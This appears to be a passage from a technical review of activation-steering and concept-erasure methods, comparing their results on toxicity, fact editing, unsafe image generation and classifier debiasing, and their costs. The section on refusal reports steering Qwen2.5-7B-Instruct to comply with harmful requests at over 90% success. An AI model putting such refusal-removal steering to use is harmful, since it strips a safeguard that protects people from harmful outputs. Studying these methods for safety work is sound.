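CHaRS produced a smaller share of toxic continuations than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B (0.53% against 0.67%), Llama3-8B (1.23% against 1.93%) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.03% against 1.80%), though its Wikipedia perplexity was slightly higher on all three. When 44 people chose between pairs of images, they preferred CHaRS's sketch-style images to Linear-AcT's 79% of the time, but its cyberpunk-style images only 54% of the time. Neither test included a plain difference of means, so neither shows what the clusters add to a mean shift.

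A test on refusal compared steering with and without matching the spread. The aim was to make chat models comply with harmful requests, and the table gives the success rate on 104 requests for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method in the second row also rescales every activation to match its spread within each pair of clusters.

| | One cluster | Five clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 91.3% | 95.2% |
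| Shift and rescale | 85.6% | 86.5% |

Rescaling made the results worse, and the paper suggests that a lack of data may be the cause. That could be true with five clusters, but it is a weak explanation with one, because 416 harmful and 512 harmless training prompts are enough to estimate an activation's standard deviation to within a few per cent.

The gain from clustering is also uncertain, since it comes to four requests out of 104. The number of clusters had no consistent effect, and the researchers reported the best result from the several numbers they tried.

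### Why the displacements average out

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, shows that clustering can change much less than it seems to. If the clusters are weighted by size, their displacements always average to the difference of means.

Suppose 75% of toxic activations belong to a cluster of insults centred at 4, and 25% to a cluster of threats centred at 12, so their average is 6. Of the harmless activations, 75% belong to a cluster centred at 3 and 25% to one centred at 7, so their average is 4. The difference of means is −2. A sharp plan sends the insults to 3 and the threats to 7, while a completely blurred plan spreads both over the two harmless clusters, so both move towards 4.

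| Plan | Insults (75%) | Threats (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| Blurred | 0 | −8 | −2 |

The same thing happens with any number of clusters. The weighted average displacement is the average destination minus the average starting point. The average starting point is the source mean, and the average destination is the target mean because the plan fills each target cluster exactly to its size, whichever source clusters the activations come from.

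Let *pᵢ* be the share of source activations in cluster *i*, *Dᵢ* the cluster's displacement, and *wᵢ*(*x*) the weight that an activation *x* gives it. The activation then moves by

difference of means + Σᵢ (*wᵢ*(*x*) − *pᵢ*)*Dᵢ*

Clustering therefore matters only when an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the sharp plan, an activation with 90% of its weight on threats moves by −4.6. An activation with 27% on threats, close to their 25% share, moves by −2.08, almost the same as with a plain shift.

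The released CHaRS code for toxicity produces weights like those in the second case. It forms four clusters from the averages of whole texts. Their centres lie close together and far from any individual token, so each token is about equally far from all four. Makarov found that the average move differed from the difference of means by only 0.7% to 2.7%.

Makarov then used the released code to compare CHaRS with Mean-AcT at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Before the run, he set equivalence margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The methods were equivalent within these margins in all eight tests, which covered both models, two strengths and both measures. CHaRS's toxicity ranged from 1.6% below Mean-AcT's to 3.1% above it.

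Makarov also didn't see the advantage over Linear-AcT that the CHaRS paper reports on Gemma2-2B, and he didn't test the two larger models, where the paper reports bigger gains. His results may not apply to refusal, because the refusal experiments use last-token activations. When he fitted CHaRS to last-token activations with the same settings, it beat the difference of means at reducing Granite's toxicity.

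### A map with 32 clusters

To give clustering a better chance, Makarov built a map whose weights could differ far more from the cluster sizes. He fitted it to about 30,000 individual tokens from each set, using 32 clusters and a sharp plan. He also made each activation depend mostly on its nearest clusters. He then steered one middle layer while the models continued 3,000 toxic prompts.

At strength 1, the map did not differ significantly from a difference of means. At strength 3, it left 37–39% less toxicity on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, depending on the random starting point for the clustering. In the main run, continuations scored as toxic fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

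Steering at this strength damages the text. At strength 3, the difference of means alone raised the perplexity of the continuations by about a third, and the clustered map raised it somewhat further. But the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the clustered map's toxicity. At equal toxicity, the clustered map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

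The main scorer and the steering maps were both trained on Jigsaw comments, which could exaggerate the improvement. Two classifiers trained on other data also showed the improvement on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma.

It isn't clear why the map works better. Makarov tested a control map with the same clusters and plan that gave every cluster nearly equal weight, whatever its size or distance. The control adds almost the same vector to every token, but that vector isn't the difference of means, because the weights don't follow the cluster sizes. At strength 3, toxicity was about 30% lower with the control than with the difference of means on both models. The 32-cluster map was clearly better than the control on Granite, but not on Gemma.

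So some of the gain may come from a better single vector. The control also pushed 4–10% harder in the direction of the difference of means, which would explain part of its advantage. A useful next test is to average the 32-cluster map's moves and add that average to every token. If this worked as well as the map itself, tokens would not need to be treated differently.

The transport plan mattered once each activation's displacement depended mainly on nearby clusters. With the more blurred plan from the CHaRS code, the 32-cluster map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. A blurred plan moves every cluster towards the same overall average. If a cluster is mostly commas, its displacement includes the difference between a comma and an average token, and strength 3 triples that difference.

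### Steering compressed models

People often compress a model's weights to save memory. This slightly changes the activations, which could make a map with many clusters less effective. Makarov tested two common formats, INT8 and NF4, which store each weight in eight and four bits respectively. At strength 3, the 32-cluster map still removed 88–92% of the toxicity of the unsteered compressed models. It left 29–46% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 56–60% less on Granite.

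Users may not need to refit the map after compressing a model. On models compressed with NF4, a map fitted to the original model did not leave significantly more toxicity than one fitted to the compressed model. Given the uncertainty in the results, any increase is at most 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering with the difference of means. NF4 raised the toxicity of unsteered Granite by 12%, so compressed models need a new toxicity test whether or not the map is refitted.

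### Matching correlations as well

Linear-AcT matches the spread of each activation separately. Singh and colleagues' second map, MiMiC, also matches the correlations between activations:

*T*(*x*) = *m*ₜ + *W*(*x* − *m*ₛ), where *W* = *A*^(−1/2)(*A*^(1/2)*BA*^(1/2))^(1/2)*A*^(−1/2)

Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₜ are the source and target averages, and *A* and *B* are the source and target covariance matrices, which record the variance of each activation and how each pair of activations varies together. For bell-shaped distributions, this is the exact optimal transport map.

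Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both toxic and harmless text, but their correlation is 0.8 in toxic text and −0.8 in harmless text. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT change nothing, but MiMiC moves (1, 1) to (0.33, 0.33) and (1, −1) to (3, −3), which gives the steered activations the harmless correlation. Because MiMiC can stretch activations threefold, a poorly estimated correlation could distort them severely.

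Singh and colleagues compared MiMiC with a mean shift on GPT-2 large. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. These maximums averaged 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with the mean shift and 0.29 with MiMiC. But the text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with the mean shift and 30.7 with MiMiC. They tested each method at only one strength, so a stronger mean shift might have done as well as MiMiC.

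The evidence from their gender-bias experiment is stronger. They trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies, and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women in the same profession. With activations from Llama 2-7B, the typical gap was 0.143 before steering, 0.139 after a shift and 0.085 with MiMiC. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. Biographies of the same gender still tended to cluster after the shift, but MiMiC reduced this clustering to the level expected by chance among each biography's 128 nearest neighbours. In a similar test on dialect bias, however, the shift and MiMiC did about equally well.

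*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to change facts a model has learned. It collects source activations from about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is", and target activations from the same prompts preceded by an instruction that leads the model to give the new answer. These prompts form matched pairs, but the pairing doesn't affect the map, which uses only the average and covariance matrix of each set of activations.

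| Success rate | Mean shift | Full-covariance map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, original prompts | 85.1% | 97.0% |
| GPT2-XL, new paraphrases | 35.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-7B, original prompts | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Llama 2-7B, new paraphrases | 40.7% | 82.0% |

This is the clearest advantage over a shift in any of these studies. The task probably suits the method because every paraphrase should lead to the same next word. Target activations in the last layer should therefore be tightly grouped, and a map that matches their spread brings the activations of differently worded prompts closer together, while a shift leaves them as far apart as before. In toxicity reduction, the model should still be able to write many different sentences, so there is less reason to bring activations together.

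The benefit was less consistent when Scialanga and colleagues tested the logical consequences of an edit, such as who the new president's son is. On GPT2-XL, the full-covariance map beat the mean shift by only one to two percentage points on three kinds of consequence. On Llama 2-7B, it beat the shift by 24 points on one kind but by only seven and three on the others.

### Moving around a sphere

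All the maps so far can change the length of an activation vector. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that these lengths vary little within a layer, typically by 2.5% to 7.3% of their average. Their method, COBRAS, treats activations as points on a sphere and changes only their direction.

COBRAS begins with a Schrödinger bridge, the random process from the source distribution to the target distribution that differs least from ordinary diffusion on the sphere. The bridge gives each training example a weight. During generation, COBRAS moves an activation along the sphere in small steps, towards desired examples and away from undesired ones, with nearby examples having the most influence. It steers less when the activation already points the right way or when the prompt is unlike the training data.

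Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with a difference of means (CAA) and the two spread-matching maps. The table gives toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API.

| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.255 | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.194 |
| CAA | 0.076 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.119 |
| MiMiC | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.199 | 0.181 |
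| COBRAS | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.114 |

CAA removed more toxicity than MiMiC and Linear-AcT on all four models. Some of its lead comes from steering more forcefully, since its text had a perplexity of 76 on Falcon-7B, compared with 15 to 16 for the other two. But on Mistral-7B, where all three had a perplexity of about 19, CAA still left the least toxicity. It also beat both on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on every model except Falcon-7B, where Linear-AcT scored 40.0% and CAA 37.9%.

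COBRAS clearly beat CAA on Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, but their toxicity scores on Qwen2.5-7B were too close to separate. On Falcon-7B, COBRAS's text was more toxic than CAA's but had a perplexity of only 15. The curved geometry of the sphere seems to help, because COBRAS did worse on Llama3.1-8B without it. Unlike CAA, though, COBRAS also chooses a new direction and strength for each activation, so we can't tell from comparing the two methods how much of COBRAS's lead comes from the sphere.

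## Removing concepts from image generators and classifiers

"Concept removal" can mean at least three tasks. One is to stop an image generator from drawing something, such as an elephant. Another is to erase a concept from the vectors a classifier uses, so that a skin-cancer classifier ignores the ruler photographed next to a mole. A third is to make a language model avoid a topic, as in toxicity reduction. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A generator can represent an elephant internally without drawing it, and a network can keep using a concept that no linear classifier can detect.

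Images are useful for studying paired data because exact pairs are easy to make. An experimenter can stamp a word on a photograph and leave everything else unchanged, but can rarely change how toxic a sentence is without changing something else about it.

### Pictures without pink elephants

Image generators often draw an object because the prompt says to leave it out. Rodríguez and colleagues saw this in SDXL and FLUX, two models that turn random noise into an image over several steps. SDXL has a separate field for unwanted content, but using it didn't reliably keep the object out.

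They tested AcT on three objects: a pink elephant, a white bear and a gorilla. For each object, they:

1. Took 2,048 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.
2. Had a language model write phrases asking for the object, and added them to the captions. The longer prompts formed the source set and the original captions formed the target set.
3. Fitted maps from the source activations to the target activations.
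4. Took 512 new captions, added a negated phrase such as "without a pink elephant", and generated images at different steering strengths.

CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, supplied both scores. The concept score was the share of images that CLIP matched to "a picture of [the object]" rather than "a picture of something". The content score was the similarity between the image and the original caption.

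Linear-AcT removed the objects more effectively than ITI-C and kept more of the caption's content. In one example, a pink elephant next to a plate of rice and broccoli gradually disappears as the intervention strength rises from 0 to 1. ITI-C needed a stronger intervention to reduce the objects, and at that strength the images no longer showed what the caption described.

ITI-C failed to remove concepts, but it could add styles such as cyberpunk. Its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, whereas Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of 1 on both models. On SDXL, Linear-AcT raised the share of images in the desired style from about 12% to about 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt.

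As in the style experiments, the two sets of prompts were built to match, although AcT doesn't use the matching. So the negation test doesn't show whether AcT would work on elephant prompts and elephant-free prompts from unrelated sources.

Rodríguez and colleagues report in the final version of *LinEAS* that their second method also beat existing steering methods at removing concepts from single-step image generators, which produce a picture in one pass. Such generators probably suit LinEAS because training its maps requires backpropagating through the network.

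### Unsafe images and aligned prompts

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) concluded that transport needs better-matched data to make image generators safer. They argue that the safe and unsafe prompts in existing collections are too loosely related to each other, so a steering method could learn accidental differences between them. In March 2026 they introduced a paired dataset and a method trained on it, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT).

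The dataset has 2,300 pairs of prompts in 23 categories, from hate symbols to counterfeiting. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts, with instructions to keep the scene similar and add only the unsafe detail. In a good pair, for example, one prompt describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow and the other adds a swastika in its centre. Chrabąszcz and colleagues say they kept only pairs whose text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

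This filter can't have been very strict, because the dataset has 2,300 pairs both before and after filtering, and one published example has a similarity of 0.684. Even above the threshold, some pairs differ in more than the intended concept. One matches a person chewing sugar-free gum with a close-up of rotting food in a decayed tooth, which changes the subject and the camera angle as well as making the image disgusting.

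CAT averages a layer's activations over all tokens to get a vector *z*, then shifts every token by the same amount:

shift = α × *g*(*z*) × (*T*(*z*) − *z*)

Here α is the strength, *T* is a small neural network that predicts a safe activation, and *g* is a gate that is either 0 or 1. One kind of gate opens only when *z* lies inside an ellipsoid around the unsafe training examples, so that ordinary prompts pass through unchanged. Training minimises

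‖*s* − *T*(*u*)‖ + λ‖*s* − *T*(*s*)‖

where *u* comes from an unsafe prompt and *s* from its safe partner. The second term penalises changes to safe activations, which LinEAS's loss does not do.

CAT needs paired data because the first term of its loss compares each unsafe activation with its own partner. If we shuffled the partners, *T* would be trained to predict a random safe activation, and it would minimize the loss by giving the same central value for every prompt. Linear-AcT avoids this by sorting the activations, so the need for pairs comes from CAT's loss rather than from transport itself. A distributional loss like the one in LinEAS could train the same network on unpaired prompts.

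Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested CAT on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens. The attack success rate in the table is the percentage of unsafe prompts for which ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, flagged the resulting image. The CLIP score measures how well images fit ordinary COCO captions. The table shows each method's results at its best setting.

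| Method | Z-Image attack success | Z-Image CLIP | Infinity attack success | Infinity CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-AcT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

CAT's advantage over the difference of means is clear only on Infinity. The test set was a tenth of the data, or 230 unsafe prompts, so the gap on Z-Image is 16 unsafe images against 22. The comparison also favours CAT, because its result is the best of 48 combinations of gate, strength and penalty, while each of the other methods had only 16 combinations to choose from.

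Some of the results depend heavily on the settings. On Infinity, the attack success rate with CAT stayed between 4.8% and 5.7% with the chosen gate and a penalty weight λ of 0.5. With the same gate and a weight of 0.25 or 0.75, it never fell below 21%. On Z-Image, the chosen version had an attack success rate of 7.0% at full strength but 27.0% at strength 0.75.

The best version of CAT on Z-Image had no gate, and the best on Infinity used a simple box around the unsafe values, an idea taken from AcT. The ellipsoidal gate apparently never opened on Z-Image, since every method tested with it had the same attack success rate, 34.8%, at every strength. The extra term in the loss seems to have done more than the gate to protect ordinary images. Steering only the text encoder on Z-Image lowered the attack success rate to 2.2%, with a CLIP score of 0.32, so most of the removal there probably happens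 before the model starts generating the image.

Linear-AcT ruined images here at a quarter of full strength, which is hard to reconcile with the SDXL and FLUX results, where Rodríguez and colleagues kept most of the content at full strength. The models differ, but the Linear-AcT baseline used here may also have differed from the published method.

A test on synthetic two-dimensional data supports the same conclusion. The unsafe points formed a horizontal oval and the safe points a vertical one with the same centre. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that Linear-AcT squeezed the unsafe points into a thin strip, and they blame its inability to rotate. But rotation isn't necessary, because scaling each axis can turn one oval into the other. If the unsafe oval's spreads are 4 across and 1 up, and the safe oval's are 1 across and 4 up, it is enough to multiply the horizontal values by 1/4 and the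 vertical values by 4. If the points in each oval are normally distributed, a correctly fitted Linear-AcT should find almost exactly those multipliers.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues showed that paired data can train a useful map. They didn't compare aligned prompts with shuffled or loosely related ones, so their results don't show that the difference of means or Linear-AcT would have done worse without the pairs.

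### Erasing a concept from a classifier's input

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, does compare paired with unpaired data. It tests 16 ways of finding a concept's direction in three vision models: CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. Each model turns an image into a vector of 768 numbers, which a small classifier uses to make a prediction.

Most of the methods learned from 500 images with the concept and 500 without. For synthetic concepts, such as a watermark, the images formed true pairs. For real photographs, the negative examples were random images that lacked the concept.

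To remove a concept, Zaigrajew and colleagues delete the part of the vector *h* that lies along the concept's direction *v*, which has length 1:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*ᵀ*h*)*v*

If *h* is (5, 0) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *v*ᵀ*h* is 3 and *h*′ is (3.2, −2.4). Removing the component along *v* requires no choice of strength, so the comparison depends only on the direction. But it also changes images that never had the concept, unless *v*ᵀ*h* is already zero for them.

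Zaigrajew and colleagues tested how much damage this can do on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They removed 39 attributes one at a time, including moustaches and eyeglasses, and measured how much less accurately a classifier told men from women in images that lacked the attribute. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. LAT is the principal-component method from RepE. A support vector machine is a linear classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two sets.

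| Direction | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| AurA | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| LAT with random pairs | 2.8 | 33.9 | 25.1 |

Confounding probably explains much of the damage from the difference of means. Nearly all the training faces with a moustache are male, compared with about 40% of the others. The difference of means for "moustache" therefore includes about 60% of the average difference between men and women, which the classifier needs. A separate classifier trained to detect moustaches can give less weight to features that indicate sex and more to those that indicate a moustache.

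The similarity between directions supports this explanation. On DINOv2, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each attribute's direction and the closest direction for any other attribute. The average was 0.82 for directions from the difference of means and 0.17 for directions from the support vector machine.

The Waterbirds dataset shows how choosing better examples can help without exact pairs. It contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the land birds in the training data appear on land. When Zaigrajew and colleagues sampled at random, their "land" direction mostly captured the kind of bird. They then compared land birds on land with land birds on water, and did the same for water birds. With this balanced data, the difference of means did less damage than the support vector machine on CLIP and SigLIP, but more on DINOv2. They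 consider the dataset low quality because "land" and "water" are almost opposites, but the result is consistent with the case for balancing unpaired sets.

Low damage can also mean that a method removed very little. CelebA has no matching photographs of men with and without their moustaches, so researchers can't use it to check whether the classifier now treats a man with a moustache as if he had shaved. They can run the equivalent check for watermarks because the photograph without the watermark is available.

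### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, guarantees a kind of removal using only labels for which examples contain the concept. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Let *d* be the difference of means between the two classes, *m* the average of all the vectors and *C* their covariance matrix. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE replaces *x* with

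*x* − *d* × [*d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*x* − *m*)] / [*d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*d*]

The fraction works like a linear classifier, measuring how strongly *x* shows the concept. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of the difference of means, so both classes end up with the average *m*. After this, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the fitted data better than one that ignores the vector. Among edits of the form *Ax* + *b* that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least on average. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, including the later layers of a network, and it holds only approximately for new data. LEACE also doesn't separate a concept from its confounds, so erasing "moustache" will also erase some information about sex. An image generator may still draw moustaches after the edit.

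Zaigrajew and colleagues left LEACE out of their benchmark partly because it needs a covariance matrix. Each image is represented by 768 numbers, so the matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 500 images per class. They also left out methods that repeat the simple projection until a linear classifier can no longer find the concept, because each extra projection may remove unrelated information.

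### A direct test of pairing

For the watermark test, Zaigrajew and colleagues stamped the word "husky" on images of cats and "church" on images of goldfish. With CLIP, the watermarks lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on the cats and 24 on the goldfish. With SigLIP, the drops were 16 and 12 points. The watermarks had no effect on DINOv2, which didn't learn from text.

They then compared paired and unpaired training data. The paired set contained each photograph with and without the watermark. The unpaired set used different photographs for the watermarked and clean images, but took both from the same ten classes. This is very close to the CAA experiment proposed earlier, in which only the pairing changes.

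The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the watermark that steering fails to recover. If accuracy is 90% on clean images, 50% with the watermark and 80% after steering, the score is 10/40 = 0.25. A score of 0 means full recovery, and a score above 1 means steering lowered accuracy further. Each cell gives the paired score, then the unpaired one.

| Direction | Cats, CLIP | Cats, SigLIP | Goldfish, CLIP | Goldfish, SigLIP |
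|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| AurA | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.39 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.49 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| LAT | 0.00 → 1.3 | 0.04 → 3.1 | 0.00 → 3.6 | 0.15 → 2.2 |

Breaking the pairs barely changed the results for the difference of means and AurA, but it made LAT worse than no intervention. This is because unrelated photographs differ mostly in what they show, and removing the direction of those differences destroys information the classifier needs.

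The two trained classifiers did slightly better with unpaired data in most cases, possibly because it contains twice as many different photographs. Many of the differences in score are within the variation between runs, however. The test also used only 50 images of cats. With SigLIP, the watermark changed the prediction for only about eight of them, so one image can change the score by more than a tenth.

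With true pairs, LAT had the best or joint-best score in all four columns, so pairing helps a method designed to use it. However, its direction was poor at detecting the watermark, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, compared with at least 0.99 for the support vector machine. The direction that best detects a concept is therefore not always the best one to remove. The support vector machine left much of the watermark's effect in place on CelebA, which may partly explain why it did little damage there.

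Choosing relevant images sometimes mattered more than pairing them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues trained only on pairs of cat images, logistic regression's score for cats with SigLIP fell from 0.49 to 0.09. Training only on goldfish images lowered its score for goldfish with CLIP from 0.32 to zero.

These results come from 500 examples per side, enough that sampling noise in the difference of means is already small. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report that directions stabilize with fewer examples when the data are paired. However, their paired set contained only cats, while the unpaired set covered all ten classes, so part of the reduction may come from the narrower subject. The test doesn't show whether 32 pairs would work better than 32 + 32 unpaired images.

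Exact pairs also can't help when deleting one direction is the wrong edit. Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the experiment with blurred photographs, each paired with a sharp original. With SigLIP, the difference of means separated the two sets perfectly, but removing that direction recovered only 9% of the lost accuracy. Blurring destroys detail that no projection can restore, while a watermark is an addition that the edit can remove.

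## What each approach costs in data, computing and labour

Many of the comparisons so far have been close enough that the choice between methods can depend on how much data, computing and labour each one needs. Learning a steering edit on a small model takes from a few seconds to about ten minutes with any of them. Choosing the settings and preparing the examples can easily take longer, and published training times exclude both.

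### How many examples

Li and colleagues write that ITI needs as few as 40 samples. They probably mean questions, since 40 is about 5% of TruthfulQA's 817. At an average of 7.3 labelled answers per question, 40 questions would give nearly 300 labelled examples, which fits the "few hundred" in the abstract.

For activation transport, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences per side to add a concept to text and 2,048 prompts per side to change images. Linear-AcT can work with far fewer. In the LinEAS toxicity test, with 32 sentences per side, it removed about 40% of Gemma2-2B's toxicity on TET, while ITI-C removed nearly 50% and LinEAS 70%. Rodríguez and colleagues also found 32 prompts per side were enough for image styles. Ten people compared images steered by ITI-C, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, and preferred the LinEAS image 63% of the time.

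More data doesn't always help much. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) steered two small models towards truthful answers, first with 32 examples per side and then with 1,024. The larger sets raised Linear-AcT's MC1 score by about one point on each model, or roughly eight of the 817 questions. LinEAS gained 0.2 points on Gemma-2-2B and nothing on Llama-3.2-3B. In the toxicity tests, ITI-C gained much more from the same increase in data, so the amount of data worth collecting depends on the method as well as the task.

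Recent studies with paired data use a similar range of dataset sizes. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs per behaviour, and 70% to 78% of the resulting vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs per task for their method, AUSteer, although 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well on Gemma2-9B.

AUSteer probably needs more pairs because it uses them to choose which activations to steer. It scores each activation by the share of pairs in which the positive example has the higher value, or the lower value if that is more common. For an activation unrelated to the task, the share of higher values should be 50%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points at 50 pairs and 1.6 at 1,000. With only 50 pairs, a search through hundreds of thousands of activations would find many that look useful by chance.

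### Training time

With 32 sentences per side, Rodríguez and colleagues needed 4 seconds to fit ITI-C, 16 seconds for Linear-AcT, 564 seconds for LinEAS and 5,940 seconds for their reinforcement-learning baseline.

ITI-C and Linear-AcT are fast because the language model only has to process the examples. ITI-C then fits small classifiers to the recorded activations, and Linear-AcT sorts the values and applies a formula. Fitting the layers one after another requires running each layer twice, once to fit its map and once to pass on the steered activations. For 64 sentences, this is equivalent to 128 passes through the model.

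LinEAS has no such formula, because changing an early map alters the activations that every later map receives. It takes 1,000 training steps with 32 source sentences each, or 32,000 forward passes, each followed by a backward pass that needs roughly as much computation. The total is about 500 times as much computation as Linear-AcT needs, but LinEAS took only 35 times as long, probably because fixed overheads account for much of Linear-AcT's 16 seconds. The backward passes also need extra memory to store intermediate results.

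Reinforcement learning took 99 minutes. The model has to generate text one token at a time, and the classifier has to score that text before each weight update.

These gaps may change with more data, because Linear-AcT's computation grows with the number of sentences, while LinEAS's depends mainly on the number of steps and the batch size. Even with 32 sentences per side, LinEAS took less than ten minutes, which is little time for an edit that someone will use many times.

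### Storage and running costs

The edits are tiny compared with the models. For Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues list about 2,300 parameters for CAA at one layer, 60,000 for ITI-C, 120,000 for Linear-AcT, 240,000 for LinEAS, 540,000 for ReFT and 800,000 for reinforcement learning. LinEAS has twice as many as Linear-AcT here only because it was applied to twice as many layers, and on Qwen-7B both used 200,000. At four bytes each, 240,000 parameters take up 0.91 megabytes. AUSteer needs at most 100 multipliers.

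Many of these edits can run at essentially no extra cost, because a user can build them into the model's weights. ITI is the simplest case. Once a user has fixed the strength, ITI adds the same vector to a layer's attention output for every token:

bias = α Σₕ σₕ *Q*ₕθₕ

A linear layer can store a constant steering vector as its bias term. LLaMA's attention layers have no bias term, so the user has to create one, but the only extra computation is one vector addition per layer.

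Linear-AcT and LinEAS also rescale activations. At strength λ, the map ω*a* + β becomes

*a*′ = ω̃*a* + λβ, with ω̃ = 1 + λ(ω − 1)

If the preceding linear layer computes *a* = *wx* + *c*, then

*a*′ = (ω̃*w*)*x* + (ω̃*c* + λβ)

This is another linear layer of the same size. In the earlier example, ω was 0.5 and β was 0, so ω̃ is 0.75 at strength 0.5. If the original layer computes 4*x* + 2, the new one computes 3*x* + 1.5. An input of 1.5 used to produce 8 and now produces 6, the same output as with a separate steering step.

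The user can fold AUSteer's multipliers into the model's weights in the same way, and can fold in full-covariance maps such as MiMiC by multiplying two matrices in advance. Folding helps MiMiC most, because applying its map separately in Gemma2-2B would take 5.3 million multiplications per layer for every token.

Folding has some limits:

- The strength is fixed until someone changes the weights again.
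- The edit applies to every token. Ordinary CAA leaves the user's prompt alone, so a folded version would behave differently.
- Rescaling the residual stream doesn't fold into the preceding layer, because the stream is a sum of many layers' outputs. Adding a constant to it does.
- An edit that depends on the input doesn't fold. This rules out DSAS's detectors, COBRAS and the clustered maps.

AcT changes only activations that fall within the range observed in the source data. This restriction means its map cannot be folded into the model's weights, so the version of AcT that Rodríguez and colleagues used for their toxicity results adds some computation at run time.

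Linear-AcT adds little computation in practice. It does one multiplication and one addition for each of 120,000 activations, while Gemma2-2B uses more than two billion weights to process a token. The restriction doubles the storage to about 1.8 megabytes. Methods that run the model again for each input, such as the stronger variant of RepE, need much more computation.

### The cost of tuning

ITI has two settings, the number of heads and the strength. Li and colleagues chose both by testing a range of values, and they advise users to find the strength by trial and error. They also hold back a fifth of the labelled answers to rank the heads, which would be about 13 answers in a dataset of 64. Around a dozen of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads would get at least 11 of those 13 right even if all the heads' predictions were random, so using a very small dataset reduces the labelling work but can lead to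 a poor choice of heads.

Steering strengths don't carry over well between models either. Ong and colleagues looked for the strongest steering that left the text coherent, and expressed its strength relative to the typical length of an activation. Depending on the behaviour, the limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

A short search may be enough to tune a steering method. Feng and colleagues tuned AUSteer separately for every task, and the best steering strength ranged from 8 to 100 and the best number of steered activations from 2 to 100. A search using 100 validation examples took about five minutes for one task on an H100 GPU. With the settings found this way, Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 61.0% accuracy over five tasks, compared with 61.3% after a full search and 56.0% without steering.

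Five minutes is 75 times as long as ITI-C's training. Two such searches would take longer than training LinEAS, though the models and hardware differ. A fair comparison should therefore include the computing time and labels used for tuning, since someone has to provide the validation examples or a classifier to score the output.

Checking for side effects can take even more computing. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 responses per model to measure how steering each behaviour affected the others. Their reported times imply roughly three GPU-hours per steered behaviour, including scoring by a judge model. To screen for side effects with less computing, they trained a forecasting method on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time. The forecasts could help a user decide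 which side effects to test for, but they aren't accurate enough to replace testing.

### Does transport avoid tuning?

Linear-AcT's strength can usually be set to 1 without a search, but users still have to choose which layers to steer, and the best choice for one model doesn't always work for another. The normalisation layers that Rodríguez and colleagues steered to reduce toxicity in Gemma2-2B don't exist in Llama3-8B. In their tests on Gemma2-2B, however, a poor choice of layers did less harm with Linear-AcT than with ITI-C.

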